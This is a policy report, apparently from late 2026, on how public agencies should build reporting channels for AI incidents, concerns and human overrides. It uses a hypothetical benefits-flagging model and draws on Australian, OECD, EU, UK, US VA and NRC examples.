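# Internal reporting channels for AI safety concerns and incidents in public agencies

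## What agencies are being asked to set up

An internal reporting channel is a defined way to get a concern or incident to someone with the duty and power to act on it. Airlines and hospitals have run such channels for decades, and public agencies are now building them for artificial intelligence. Officials increasingly rely on AI when they decide who gets a benefit or a visa, or which business to inspect, and the staff who work with these systems all day are often the first to see them go wrong. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the federal government on digital policy. Version 2.0 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and gave most federal agencies a year to set up reporting channels for staff and the public. In guidance from the same month, the DTA also asked agencies to record when a person steps in and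 changes what an AI system would have done.

### How an AI-assisted decision runs

A benefits agency might, for example, pay an allowance every fortnight and use a model to check the payments the night before. The model compares each payment with the recipient's declared earnings, payroll data from employers and past corrections, and flags the payments that look most likely to be wrong. In the morning, the flags appear in officers' queues. An officer opens one, sees the payment, a score and a line explaining what raised the score, and reads the file. She can then release the payment, which goes out as usual, or confirm the flag, in which case the agency holds the payment and asks the recipient for documents.

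This is an AI-assisted decision, meaning that an AI output informs, recommends or ranks, and an official decides or can step in. The model cannot stop anyone's payments by itself, but its flags determine which files an officer opens. The DTA's *Appendix D* sorts government uses of AI into types, and the model would fall under decision-making. That type includes AI whose output only has to "substantially and directly inform" a decision that could affect someone's rights or interests.

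The invented agency is similar to Services Australia, which pays Australia's federal benefits. According to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, last updated in October 2025, Services Australia does not use AI to process claims. It does list compliance and fraud detection among its uses of automation and AI, with a human making any final decision.

Work of this sort produces reports that something is wrong and records of what officers did with each flag. Reports come from whoever notices a problem. Suppose an officer sees, over a couple of months, that the model keeps flagging people who are paid every four weeks, apparently because a whole month's wages land in a single fortnight. She has released most of these payments, but that helps only the people in her own queue, and a colleague may be confirming the same flags. She needs a way to report the pattern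 to someone who can get the model changed or switched off. A recipient whose rent payment bounced also needs a way to reach that person from outside the agency.

For each flag, the agency can store the model's output, the officer's decision, the reason, and the person or role responsible, whether or not anyone has raised a concern. The part of this record that covers releases and other human interventions is the intervention log. A reviewer who sorted the records by office might find a pattern that no officer at either office could have seen, such as one office releasing 60 per cent of the flags on people with four-weekly wages and another releasing 10 per cent.

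Reports cover only the problems that someone noticed and wrote up. Records can show that two offices differ, but not whether the cause is the model, a local manager or the local labour market. A reviewer who has both can start with the officer's report about four-weekly wages and use the records to count how many people lost a payment because of the problem it describes.

An AI safety concern is a worry that an AI system is causing or could cause harm, so the officer's suspicion about four-weekly wages is a concern from the day she forms it. An AI incident is an event in which the use, misuse or failure of an AI system led to harm, such as when the agency holds a payment on a bad flag and the recipient cannot buy medicine. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone caught the problem or by luck. If a faulty data load makes the model flag every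 payment in one town, and a supervisor spots this before payday, the agency has had a near miss.

The DTA adapted its official definition of an incident from a draft by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The definition appears with *Appendix A* and the policy's other appendices. It lists harms ranging from injury and disruption of critical infrastructure to violations of human rights and breaches of privacy law, and an agency may add other circumstances. The AI must have led to the harm "directly or indirectly", so a near miss counts only if the agency adds it.

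A human intervention is any act by which a person changes, rejects, delays or stops what an AI system would otherwise produce or cause. The most common kind is the override, in which an official decides against the AI recommendation in a particular case, as when the officer releases a flagged payment. A team leader who tells staff to ignore one type of flag for a week also intervenes, as does an executive who switches the model off.

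### The Australian rules

The duty to build reporting routes sits in the policy's chapter on operations, the DTA's *Preparedness and operations*. Within 12 months of the policy taking effect, which means by 15 December 2026, each agency must have an approach to responsible AI that meets a short list of minimum conditions. Three of them concern reporting:

- a route by which staff can raise AI safety concerns and report AI incidents
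- routes by which members of the public can raise such concerns, "appropriate to the agency's AI use"
- a set procedure for dealing with AI incidents, in line with the way the agency already manages faults in its information technology

A governance body or senior executive must oversee incident remediation, and the agency must still meet its other legal obligations during that work.

The list gives almost no further detail. It sets no deadline for answering a report, doesn't provide for anonymous reports, and doesn't require agencies to tell people what happened after they reported a concern. The benefits agency could arguably meet it with an email address for officers, another on its website, and a page in the IT service desk's manual that sends AI faults to the chief operating officer. The DTA has left each agency to make the choices that determine whether officers would write to that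 address and whether anything would change if they did.

The DTA's *Standard for AI transparency statements* sets a minimum requirement for public reporting. Every agency in scope must publish a plain-language account of its AI use, with contact details people can use to make enquiries and "report AI safety concerns". This route depends on people finding the statement, and a 2026 review of federal agencies' compliance, *AI transparency in practice*, concluded that the statements are harder to find than they ought to be.

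Agencies had up to a year to comply, but the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Implementation* (2025) said they should act sooner where practicable and could run interim processes while they built the full version. The DTA (2026) staggered the dates, with the first new requirement due on 15 June 2026 and the rest in December.

### Section 6.7 of the guidance

Before an agency deploys an AI system for a use within the policy's scope, a project team must assess its likely effects. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) supplies a questionnaire for this, the AI impact assessment tool, and its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) explains how to fill it in. The benefits model would need an assessment for at least two reasons: it materially influences decisions about individuals, and it uses personal information.

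Under section 6.7, "Preparedness to intervene or disengage", of the DTA's *6. Reliability and safety*, agencies "must" develop clear pathways for staff and other relevant stakeholders to report AI safety concerns, including incidents. The section uses weaker wording for interventions, which agencies "should" document and take appropriate steps in relation to, "to ensure consistency and fairness".

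The "must" repeats an obligation already in the policy. The "should", which covers the intervention log, has no counterpart among the policy's minimum conditions for responsible AI use. An agency could therefore open a reporting inbox, keep no log, and still meet those conditions. Only one sentence of guidance recommends the log, and some teams will never reach it, because the assessment can stop after section 4 if the assessing officer rates every risk as low and the approving officer agrees.

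The sentence about interventions does at least state a purpose. Elsewhere in the guidance, the DTA distinguishes individual fairness (treating individuals similarly) from group fairness (similar outcomes across demographic groups). Both can fail in the benefits agency even when the model is not at fault. Two recipients with the same wages and the same flag may be put in different queues, so that one is paid on time and the other waits three weeks. Or officers may release flags more readily for people who write fluent English. Nobody can check for either pattern unless the agency has recorded who intervened, for whom and why. The DTA is less clear about what counts as an intervention. The term could cover every released payment or only larger acts such as pausing the model.

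Under section 6.7, people who operate a system, monitor it or are affected by its outputs should also be able to raise concerns about a decision it assisted. Agencies should be ready to disengage a system quickly and safely when they find a problem they cannot resolve. The section's examples of such problems are all security failures (a data breach, unauthorised access, a compromised system), but in section 5.2 the DTA also asks for a process for intervening or disengaging when a system misses its fairness thresholds.

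The same section advises against overreliance. Researchers call the underlying tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny "automation bias". The DTA suggests prompts that remind users to think critically, alerts when a user has accepted a risky decision, and designs that offer several options instead of one. Under section 6.8, trained operators should be able to decide when to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. An officer who has never learned that she may release a flagged payment will leave nothing in the log and is unlikely to report a fault in the model.

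### Who has to comply

The policy binds all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are federal departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth rather than separate companies or corporations. The DTA only encourages corporate Commonwealth entities to follow it. As a federal policy, it does not cover state and territory governments.

The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community are exempt, though they may adopt parts of the policy voluntarily. For several large bodies, including the Department of Home Affairs and the Australian Federal Police, the exemption covers only their intelligence role and functions. A Home Affairs officer who uses AI to help decide visas is therefore still covered by the policy. Early experiments are also exempt if they do not commit the agency to anything, put anyone at risk of harm, or create new privacy or security risks.

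Smaller agencies have flexibility in how they set this up. An agency that makes minimal use of AI could amend existing documents or assign key people to guide staff case by case, while one that uses more AI could write dedicated policies and procedures. The accountable official, the senior officer responsible for the policy in each agency, decides which approach to take. The DTA does not exempt agencies outright because they are small, so a small tribunal with one transcription tool still needs some way for staff and the public to raise a concern. A paragraph in its IT incident procedure and a named contact might be enough.

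Larger bodies have also adapted existing processes. By March 2026 the corporate regulator had extended its risk incident processes to AI incidents, according to the APS AI Tracker's page *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*. The tracker uses a language model to summarise changes to agencies' statements. The Department of Health and Aged Care invites readers of its transparency statement to contact it about AI safety concerns and AI-related incidents. On 20 October 2026, eight weeks before the deadline, the Department of Social Services' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* still marked the requirement that includes reporting pathways as "In development", although the department described its governance structure as substantially in place.

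### Why public agencies are a special case

In the introduction to the policy, the DTA says government has an "elevated responsibility to adopt AI safely". Private firms also use models to flag transactions, and a bank's fraud team works much like the officers in the example. One reason for holding government to a higher standard is its coercive power. The benefits agency can demand documents, cut off an income and raise a debt, and the recipient has no contract to renegotiate.

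Benefits recipients also cannot switch to another agency, because there is only one. Customers whose bank keeps freezing their cards can change banks, and a bank that loses enough customers will look at its fraud model. A benefits agency doesn't get that warning, since recipients stay however badly its model's decisions affect them, so it has to rely on reports from staff and the public to learn of problems. The difference is one of degree, since some firms are monopolies in practice, but few of them decide whether a person has any income next week.

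Agencies also have a duty to give reasons for their decisions, which applicants can request under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. A recipient may also be able to seek merits review, in which another official or a tribunal considers whether the decision was the correct or preferable one, or judicial review, in which a court considers whether it was lawful. The DTA advises agencies to notify people when AI has materially influenced an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and to have someone on staff who can answer a court's questions about it. An officer who confirmed a flag because the score was high would have little explanation to give. These duties are still developing. In December 2025 the Attorney-General's Department was leading work on a common legal framework for automated decisions, in response to the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that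 raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients.

Public records law covers more of officers' daily work than most of them probably realise. The DTA warns that the prompts, inputs and raw outputs of an AI system may be Commonwealth records under the Archives Act 1983. Agencies may not destroy or alter such records except in limited circumstances. People can also request documents under the Freedom of Information Act 1982. An intervention log would very likely fall under both laws. If an officer releases a payment and types "four-weekly wages, flag wrong" as her reason, an auditor, a tribunal or the recipient may one day read it.

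## What counts as a concern or incident, and what a report must contain

The wording of an agency's reporting form affects which problems staff report. If the form asks only for "AI incidents", the officer who keeps clearing flags on people paid every four weeks may conclude that the problem isn't worth reporting, because the model seems to be running normally and she has let most of the payments through.

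### Four working definitions

The OECD's definition is the usual reference point. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
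- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly" lead to such harm but hasn't, including a near miss. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial harm, such as when a recipient's rent payment bounces.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency adapted the OECD's definition of an incident but left out its definition of a hazard. It limited incidents to those involving AI that a federal agency, or someone under its direction, develops or uses, so the definition covers a contractor's model but not a fraudster's use of AI to forge payslips. The OECD also treats a breach of certain laws as a harm in itself, whereas the Australian text refers to "harms arising from a breach", with privacy law among its examples. Under the Australian wording, an officer who pastes a recipient's bank statement into a public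 chatbot may have broken privacy law without clearly causing an incident.

The EU's AI Act sets a much higher bar because its definition determines when the provider of a high-risk system must notify a national authority. A "serious incident" involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reportable infringements to those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" and would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected errors. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft and gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III.

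Defra's *Report an AI incident*, a page for staff of the UK's environment department, gives five examples of incidents instead of a definition. Four involve entering data into AI tools, such as personal data into any tool or sensitive government material into a public one. The fifth is sharing AI output that contains sensitive or incorrect information about real people or systems. Staff can recognise these situations without legal training, but the list gives little guidance to an officer whose model is flagging the wrong people.

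Here is how the four would probably apply to events at the benefits agency, assuming that its model would count as high-risk in the EU:

| Event | OECD | Australia | EU draft guidance | Defra's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency holds one payment on a bad flag, and the recipient goes without medicine and falls ill | Incident | Incident | Only if the illness is serious | Not clearly |
| A faulty data load flags a whole town, and a supervisor catches it before payday | Hazard | Only if the agency has added near misses | No | No |
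| The model works as specified but wrongly delays payments to carers and cleaners more often than to others | Incident, if the delays cause harm | Incident, if the delays cause harm | Possibly, if it infringes rights on a large scale | Not clearly |
| An officer pastes a bank statement into a public chatbot | Incident if it breaches a law protecting fundamental rights, otherwise a hazard at most | Incident if harm follows from the breach | No | Yes |

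### Unfair systems that work as designed

The carers and cleaners are the hardest case. Suppose the model is as accurate as the contract requires, but flags people with irregular hours more often because their earnings are harder to predict. Many of them wait longer for their money even though they declared every dollar correctly. Staff who have learned to report "errors" or "malfunctions" would see nothing to report, because the model is working as specified.

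The OECD's wording can cover harm from a system that works as designed, since harm from the mere use of a system is enough. The European Commission's draft is harder to apply to such cases. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the provider has stated. Harm from a model that fully meets its specification seems to fit neither description. Yet the draft's examples of reportable infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and the example doesn't require the system to have departed from its design.

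Harm of this kind is also spread across many people. A three-day delay for one cleaner looks trivial, and each officer sees only a few such delays. Perset and Aranda's definition includes a "series of events", so small incidents can together count as a serious one, but someone still has to tally them.

The benefits agency would do well to add near misses to the Australian definition, along with any sign that the system treats similar people differently without good reason, even if the system is working as intended. Both should appear on the form in words like these, since few officers will look up an appendix before deciding whether to report.

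### How low to set the threshold

Defra sets a very low threshold, telling staff to "Report first, investigate after." Staff who are unsure whether something counts should report it anyway, because the department considers under-reporting a far greater risk than over-reporting. The European Commission favours a high threshold for serious incidents, arguing that without one, authorities could receive a flow of reports that need no action from them.

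These positions are compatible, because a national authority receives reports from many providers while a department receives them from its own staff. Research on AI offers no settled answer. The literature broadly favours reporting, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that the proposed systems differ, and sometimes conflict, in their design and goals.

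The case for a low reporting threshold inside an agency is fairly strong. An officer who sees 20 strange flags in her queue can't know whether there are 20 or 20,000 across the country. If she waits until the harm is obvious, people will already have lost payments. Reporting a near miss can expose the same fault before anyone is hurt.

Trivial reports take time to read, but it may be less than managers fear. If 400 officers each sent one report a month, the agency would receive 4,800 a year. At 15 minutes each, a first reading would take 1,200 hours, or roughly two-thirds of one person's working year. The greater danger is that an urgent report waits for a week behind trivial ones.

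An agency can reduce that danger by setting a lower threshold for sending a report than for escalating it. Anyone with a worry could report it, and the definition of an incident would help the staff who sort reports decide which need urgent attention. This approach suits the Australian policy, which covers concerns as well as incidents but defines only incidents. It works only if staff can find related reports among thousands of others.

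### What the Veterans Affairs reviews found

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to former members of the armed forces through the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). The VA shares a patient safety reporting system with the military, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, searched those reports for ones involving AI as part of a national review of clinicians' use of chat tools.

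On 15 January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspectors considered this finding too urgent to delay. Without such a mechanism, VHA had no feedback loop and no way to detect patterns that could make the tools safer. The teams behind the chat tools had introduced them for clinical use without coordinating with VHA's own National Center for Patient Safety. The review drew on policies, internal communications, meeting minutes and interviews with leaders in VHA and the IT office.

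The VA Office of Inspector General published its full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), on 11 June. Its inspectors had finished their interviews on 2 February and their analysis on 5 February. The report covers VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general-purpose tools that staff could use with patient information. A clinician gives the tool clinical information and a prompt, and can copy the result into the patient's record.

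The department had no way to measure how much clinicians were doing this, but the inspectors found some evidence in an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes. People who share prompts are probably keener on the tools than their colleagues, so the sample is a better guide to the kinds of clinical use than to the amount. To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues of AI-generated clinical documentation. It found a hallucination rate (the rate of false or fabricated content) of 1.5 per cent, and classed 44 per cent of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

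Neither tool had the safeguards that US agencies must apply to "high-impact" AI, such as testing before deployment and ongoing monitoring. AI is high-impact when it is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on, among other things, health and safety. The department had classed 215 of its 367 AI uses as high-impact, according to figures in Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), but not the chat tools. Its leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That view had some basis in federal policy, since the White House budget office also directed agencies in its memorandum on high-impact AI to remove unnecessary bureaucracy.

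The VA Office of Inspector General called the comparison with search engines flawed. A search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chat tool generates new text, such as a draft entry for a patient's record. The department had also classed Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, and most of the shared clinical prompts had a similar function.

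An Australian agency could end up in a similar position. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's policy, an agency may assess a product such as Copilot as one complex use and take actions that match its highest risk, or it may assess each use separately. If it assesses each use separately, it can easily miss one that staff came up with themselves.

The inspectors searched the patient safety reporting system for mentions of AI and found none. The system had no label for AI. In 2025 the patient safety centre had asked the military health agency to add AI to the drop-down list of causes, but had not received a formal decision. The centre's AI lead said that a patient safety manager might file an event under the patient's outcome and never identify a chat tool's role in it.

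The reports don't mention AI, but this is almost no evidence of how often the tools contributed to harm. The tools may never have done so, or staff may not have recognised or mentioned their role. The department could not check patients' records to find out, because it could not identify which ones staff had written with AI.

The inspector general made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health:

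- review current use of the chat tools, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks
- evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools such as Ambient AI Scribe to the chat tools
- build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programs, and train staff to identify and report AI-related events

The Under Secretary agreed to the evaluation and the monitoring, and agreed "in principle" to defining permissible uses. The department set April 2027 as the target for all three. A working group will write guidance on testing, monitoring and training, with penalties for inappropriate use. The patient safety centre is leading the work to track AI risks and incidents in the reporting systems. It plans to add an AI category and run a campaign to encourage reports. The penalties could undermine that campaign, since clinicians may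 leave their use of a chat tool out of a report.

An agency that adds AI reports to an existing system can easily avoid the department's problem if it changes its forms before the reports arrive. Every form for complaints, IT faults and payment errors needs a question about whether an AI system was involved, with "don't know" as one of the answers. Triage staff should be able to correct the answer later. Without this question, an officer may describe the four-weekly wages problem accurately under "payment held in error", and someone investigating the model six months later will not find her report.

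### A minimal report form

The OECD has a list of questions from which an agency can build its form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks and databases and reduced them to 29. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four sources, and added 19 that filled gaps. Only seven are mandatory:

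- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The framework is for reports to governments and international monitors from almost anyone, including people who have never seen the system in question, which may be why the system's name and version are optional. The priorities are different for an agency's own staff, who can usually name the system but may have no documents to attach and may not want to give their names. Perset and colleagues expect others to adjust the framework, for instance by making more fields mandatory. Besides a short description, the date and the question about AI involvement, an internal form needs at least the following fields.

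**System and version.** Triage staff need both to group reports about the same fault and to tell whether an update fixed it. The version matters because a product can change while keeping its name. Copilot Chat had no web search at the time of the Veterans Affairs review and gained it later, so two reports about "Copilot" might describe tools that work quite differently. The agency should fill in the version automatically where possible.

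**Input and output.** The OECD framework has no separate field for the system's input or output in a particular case, although its optional "steps to reproduce the incident" field comes close. For a chat tool, the reporter should copy the prompt and the response into the report, because the same prompt may produce a different answer later.

**Human action.** The reporter states whether people accepted, changed, ignored or never saw the output. This helps an investigator distinguish a bad flag from an officer's decision to confirm it. The OECD's options for how a system relates to an incident include human error and overreliance, but a reporter shouldn't have to accuse a colleague of either. A plain account of events is enough, and the agency can get further detail from the intervention log if it has one.

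**Harm or possible harm.** The OECD's list of harm types (physical, psychological, reputational, economic and so on) would work as tick boxes. The OECD's severity scale runs from hazard to disaster, so it can include near misses. Triage staff should choose the severity, because the reporter often sees only some of the cases.

The reporter states how many people she knows were affected and describes who else might be at risk. A description such as "anyone paid every four weeks" is more useful to an investigator than a guess at the total.

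A report must state what evidence the reporter has kept. Case numbers and screenshots are usually enough, and using case numbers avoids copying personal details into another system. Evidence can disappear quickly when a supplier updates a model. In its draft, the European Commission warns providers about changes, such as modified log files, that affect whether anyone can reconstruct an incident.

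The officer in the benefits agency might fill in the form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The model flags people paid every four weeks as if they had under-declared their earnings |
| Dates | 1 September to 30 October 2026 |
| AI involved? | Yes |
| System and version | Payment-check model, version 3.2 |
| Input | In a typical case, the recipient earns $1,600 every four weeks and declares $800 a fortnight. Payroll data show the whole $1,600 in one fortnight |
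| Output | Flag with a score of 87 out of 100. Reason shown: "earnings above declared amount" |
| Human action | Released 23 of 26 such flags. Confirmed the other 3 before noticing the pattern |
| Harm or possible harm | Economic. Three late payments, the longest by nine days, and one recipient's rent payment bounced. Other officers may be confirming the same flags |
| People affected | 26 in one queue. Possibly anyone paid every four weeks |
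| Evidence kept | 26 case numbers and five screenshots |

Her report describes at least one incident, in which a recipient's rent payment bounced. It also describes 23 near misses, in which she caught the error, and a concern about other queues. Choosing only one of these labels would leave out part of what she reported, so the agency should let her describe the events and have triage staff classify them. If a colleague in another office then reports a single late payment under the same system and version, triage staff can connect the two reports, even if the colleague hasn't noticed a pattern.

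## Routes for staff, contractors and the public

The officer who noticed the four-weekly wages problem has filled in her form and now has to decide where to send it. A large agency has at least eight places that might take it, each suitable for some kinds of report but likely to lose others.

### Eight places to send a report

Most staff will go to their line manager first. The conversation takes ten minutes, and a good manager can act the same morning, perhaps by telling the team to hand-check every flag on someone with four-weekly wages. But a line manager can rarely change the model, and may have a target for confirmed flags. Other offices also tend not to hear about problems that a manager solves locally, so they may go on confirming the same kind of flag.

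A named AI contact or the accountable official can do more, such as call the supplier or have the model paused. How quickly they respond depends on who reads the mailbox. At the Department of Social Services, the accountable official is the chief information officer, who has many other duties. An agency needs someone who opens the messages every day, and a deputy for when that person is on leave. Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, since the official who receives the complaint may have argued for buying the system. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports that could damage their own reputation. An agency's executives could be tempted to do the same.

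The IT or security incident desk is probably the quickest formal route, because it already has tickets, priorities and someone on call. It works well for an outage or a leak, but it would probably not help the officer, because an analyst who checked the payment model would find it running normally, with no intruder, and close the ticket.

A report button inside the tool takes seconds to use and can attach the version, input and output automatically. If the agency bought the tool, however, the button may send reports to the supplier instead of the agency. The button also captures only one case at a time, which makes it poorly suited to reporting a suspicion about 26 cases, and the recipient whose rent payment bounced never sees it.

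An anonymous line can bring in reports from people who would otherwise stay silent, but the investigation slows down if nobody can ask the reporter which cases she meant. Software that lets her log back in under a case number helps investigators follow up. In a team of six, though, the details of her report may still identify her.

An ombudsman works outside the agency and investigates complaints from the public. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman usually expects people to complain to the agency first. Its investigations can take months, and it can recommend a remedy but can't order one.

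Internal auditors usually answer to an audit committee, not to the system's owner. They can pull records from every office, so they are well placed to check whether two offices differ in how they treat people paid every four weeks. But they mostly work to an annual plan, so a report sent in November may not lead to an audit until the following winter.

Inspectors general are independent and have legal powers to obtain documents. The Veterans Affairs inspector general moved quickly on chat tools, issuing its warning five months before its full report. But inspectors general choose which matters to pursue, and most Australian agencies don't have one.

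Most of the fast reporting routes go through people who own or operate the system, and most of the independent routes are slow, so an agency needs at least one fast route and one independent route.

### One front door or many

The officer shouldn't have to work out which of these offices to contact. One example in Wei and Heim's paper is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center. Someone who sees a spill beside a railway line makes one call, and the Center passes the report to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Railroad Administration or whoever else needs it. The benefits agency could likewise have one form and one phone number for anything that seems wrong with an AI system, and pass each report to whichever of its privacy, IT, payments and legal teams need it.

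When there are many separate channels, the reporter has to diagnose the problem to choose one, although she usually has the least information. Suppose six people run into the four-weekly wages problem in the same month. One tells her manager, one calls IT, one presses the button, two recipients phone the complaints line, and an advocate writes to the ombudsman. Nobody receives more than two reports, and each looks like an isolated case. If all six had used a single channel, one person would have six reports about the same model and would probably look for the cause.

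There is still a decent case for several reporting channels, because different people know different things. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added information to another 7 per cent that other people had also submitted.

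Several reporting routes can work if all reports go into one register. The US drug regulator's MedWatch is a single main system with different forms for different reporters. The benefits agency could offer a short form for the public and a longer one for staff, and record reports from both in the same register.

When all reports go through one channel, someone there can bury them, so it matters who runs it. The FAA handed its Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A neutral host is not enough by itself, but the benefits agency would still do better to place its channel in a risk or integrity unit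 than in the team that bought the model. It should also tell staff that they can go to audit or an outside body if the channel fails to deal with their report.

### Defra's procedure and an unfair model

Defra, the UK environment department, gives staff four steps to follow once they realise that an AI incident has happened or might have happened:

1. Stop using the tool immediately.
2. Preserve everything as it is, so that the people handling the incident can see what happened.
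3. Tell the line manager and the team's information asset owner (the person responsible for a set of data), and describe the event and the data.
4. Report it through the department's security incident process.

The instruction to "Report first, investigate after" applies throughout. If the incident involved personal data, the department may have to notify the UK's data protection regulator within 72 hours, so a day spent making sure leaves less time to do that. Defra also promises that staff will not be penalised for reporting in good faith. This matters because most incidents on Defra's list are mistakes by the reporter or a teammate, such as pasting a sensitive document into a public chatbot.

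Two instructions need clarifying before another agency copies them. The first requires staff to report to the security process, but the line manager and information asset owner then decide whether to escalate, "including to Defra's information security team". Staff could reasonably conclude that telling their manager is enough. The second requires staff to change nothing, but if personal data is involved, the page refers them to guidance on removing it. The procedure should say who takes a copy before the data is removed.

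The steps are sensible for a leak but work much less well for the model that flags carers and cleaners more often because their hours are irregular. The officer cannot stop the model. If she stops opening its flags, the payments stay in her queue and the people she is worried about wait even longer. She can easily preserve the evidence. Her information asset owner is responsible for the earnings data, but the data are accurate, and the security team will find no breach.

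Defra's list of incidents doesn't clearly cover her concern, but she might report it anyway, since the department tells staff to report when in doubt. The people who receive her report would have no obvious way to judge it.

An agency could adapt the procedure without making it much longer. If staff can't switch a model off, their first step would be to limit the harm, for example by checking the affected flags by hand and asking the system's owner whether to pause the system. The report would also go to someone who can compare outcomes across groups of recipients. The list of examples would include one about unfair treatment, so staff can recognise it.

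### Disagreement without wrongdoing

Some concerns are disagreements with a decision. Suppose the benefits agency decided last year to flag every payment that scores above 60. An analyst thinks 60 is too low because most flags between 60 and 75 turn out to be wrong. Her director has heard the argument and disagrees. Neither the IT desk nor the integrity unit can act on her concern, because there is no fault to repair or person to investigate.

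The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, lets employees and contractors formally raise disagreements on technical, legal or policy issues through its differing professional opinion programme. The NRC (2015) described such an opinion as a "conscientious expression of a judgment or position" that differs from an established view or practice. Unlike whistleblowers, those who submit one do not have to allege misconduct. The NRC approved the programme's current directive in July 2023 (NRC, 2023).

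At the NRC, the formal route comes after informal discussion. The agency expects employees to discuss differing views regularly with their immediate supervisor, and expects these discussions to settle most issues. If they don't, employees can go to other managers under an open door policy. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can use the non-concurrence process, while the differing professional opinion programme covers positions the agency has already established. Under that programme, the employee submits the case in writing, and a small panel reviews it, usually including someone from a list the employee proposed. A senior manager then makes a decision, which the employee can appeal.

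Separate routes for drafts and settled positions would suit the Australian rules quite well. An analyst could record her disagreement while the assessing officer is completing the AI impact assessment, before the agency commits to the threshold. If she sees the problem only after six months of flags, she could use the second route to reopen the decision. A small agency may struggle to find a panel that had no part in the original decision, but it could borrow a member from another agency.

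The NRC programme has needed repeated review. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* audited it in 2000. The agency's top staff official then set up a panel of managers and one union representative, which evaluated the programme's effectiveness in the NRC's *2002 Special Review Panel Report* (2002). In a later assessment, the NRC collected concerns and suggestions from staff and drafted recommendations to address the most important and most common ones. In June 2025, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held a workshop on the agency's culture with former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, and one of its four sessions dealt partly with improving the process. The repeated reviews may reflect persistent problems or a healthy habit of checking, but an agency that copies the programme should budget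 for reviews of its own.

One dispute is about how much the process should delay decisions. A more recent NRC document includes a section on updating the process so that its effects on decisions and schedules are proportionate to the opinion's safety significance. The benefits agency would face a similar choice. It could reasonably keep the model running while a panel considers the wording of an on-screen explanation. But if the analyst has evidence that thousands of people are losing income because of bad flags, the agency should consider raising the threshold until the panel finishes.

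### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. One of its controls is a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system at any point in the system's life. Under the accompanying guidance, the process should be open to employees and contractors, offer confidentiality or anonymity, and protect people from reprisals. Qualified staff with powers to investigate should run it, escalate matters to management promptly and respond within an appropriate time. A separate control requires a way for outsiders to report adverse impacts. The standard is voluntary, and an organisation seeking certification can omit a control if it justifies the omission.

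The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also published in 2023, contains less detail about staff channels. It includes practices for identifying incidents, sharing information about them, and collecting feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. It also covers ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. Organisations should include those reports in the measures they use to evaluate the system. The benefits agency would therefore treat 40 complaints about four-weekly wages as evidence about the model's performance, alongside its accuracy figures.

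The Australian policy contains nothing on anonymity or response times, so an agency could meet its minimum conditions and still fall well short of ISO's guidance. The ISO list is the better starting point for designing a staff channel, and NIST's link between reports and evaluation is a useful addition.

### Affected people and their advocates

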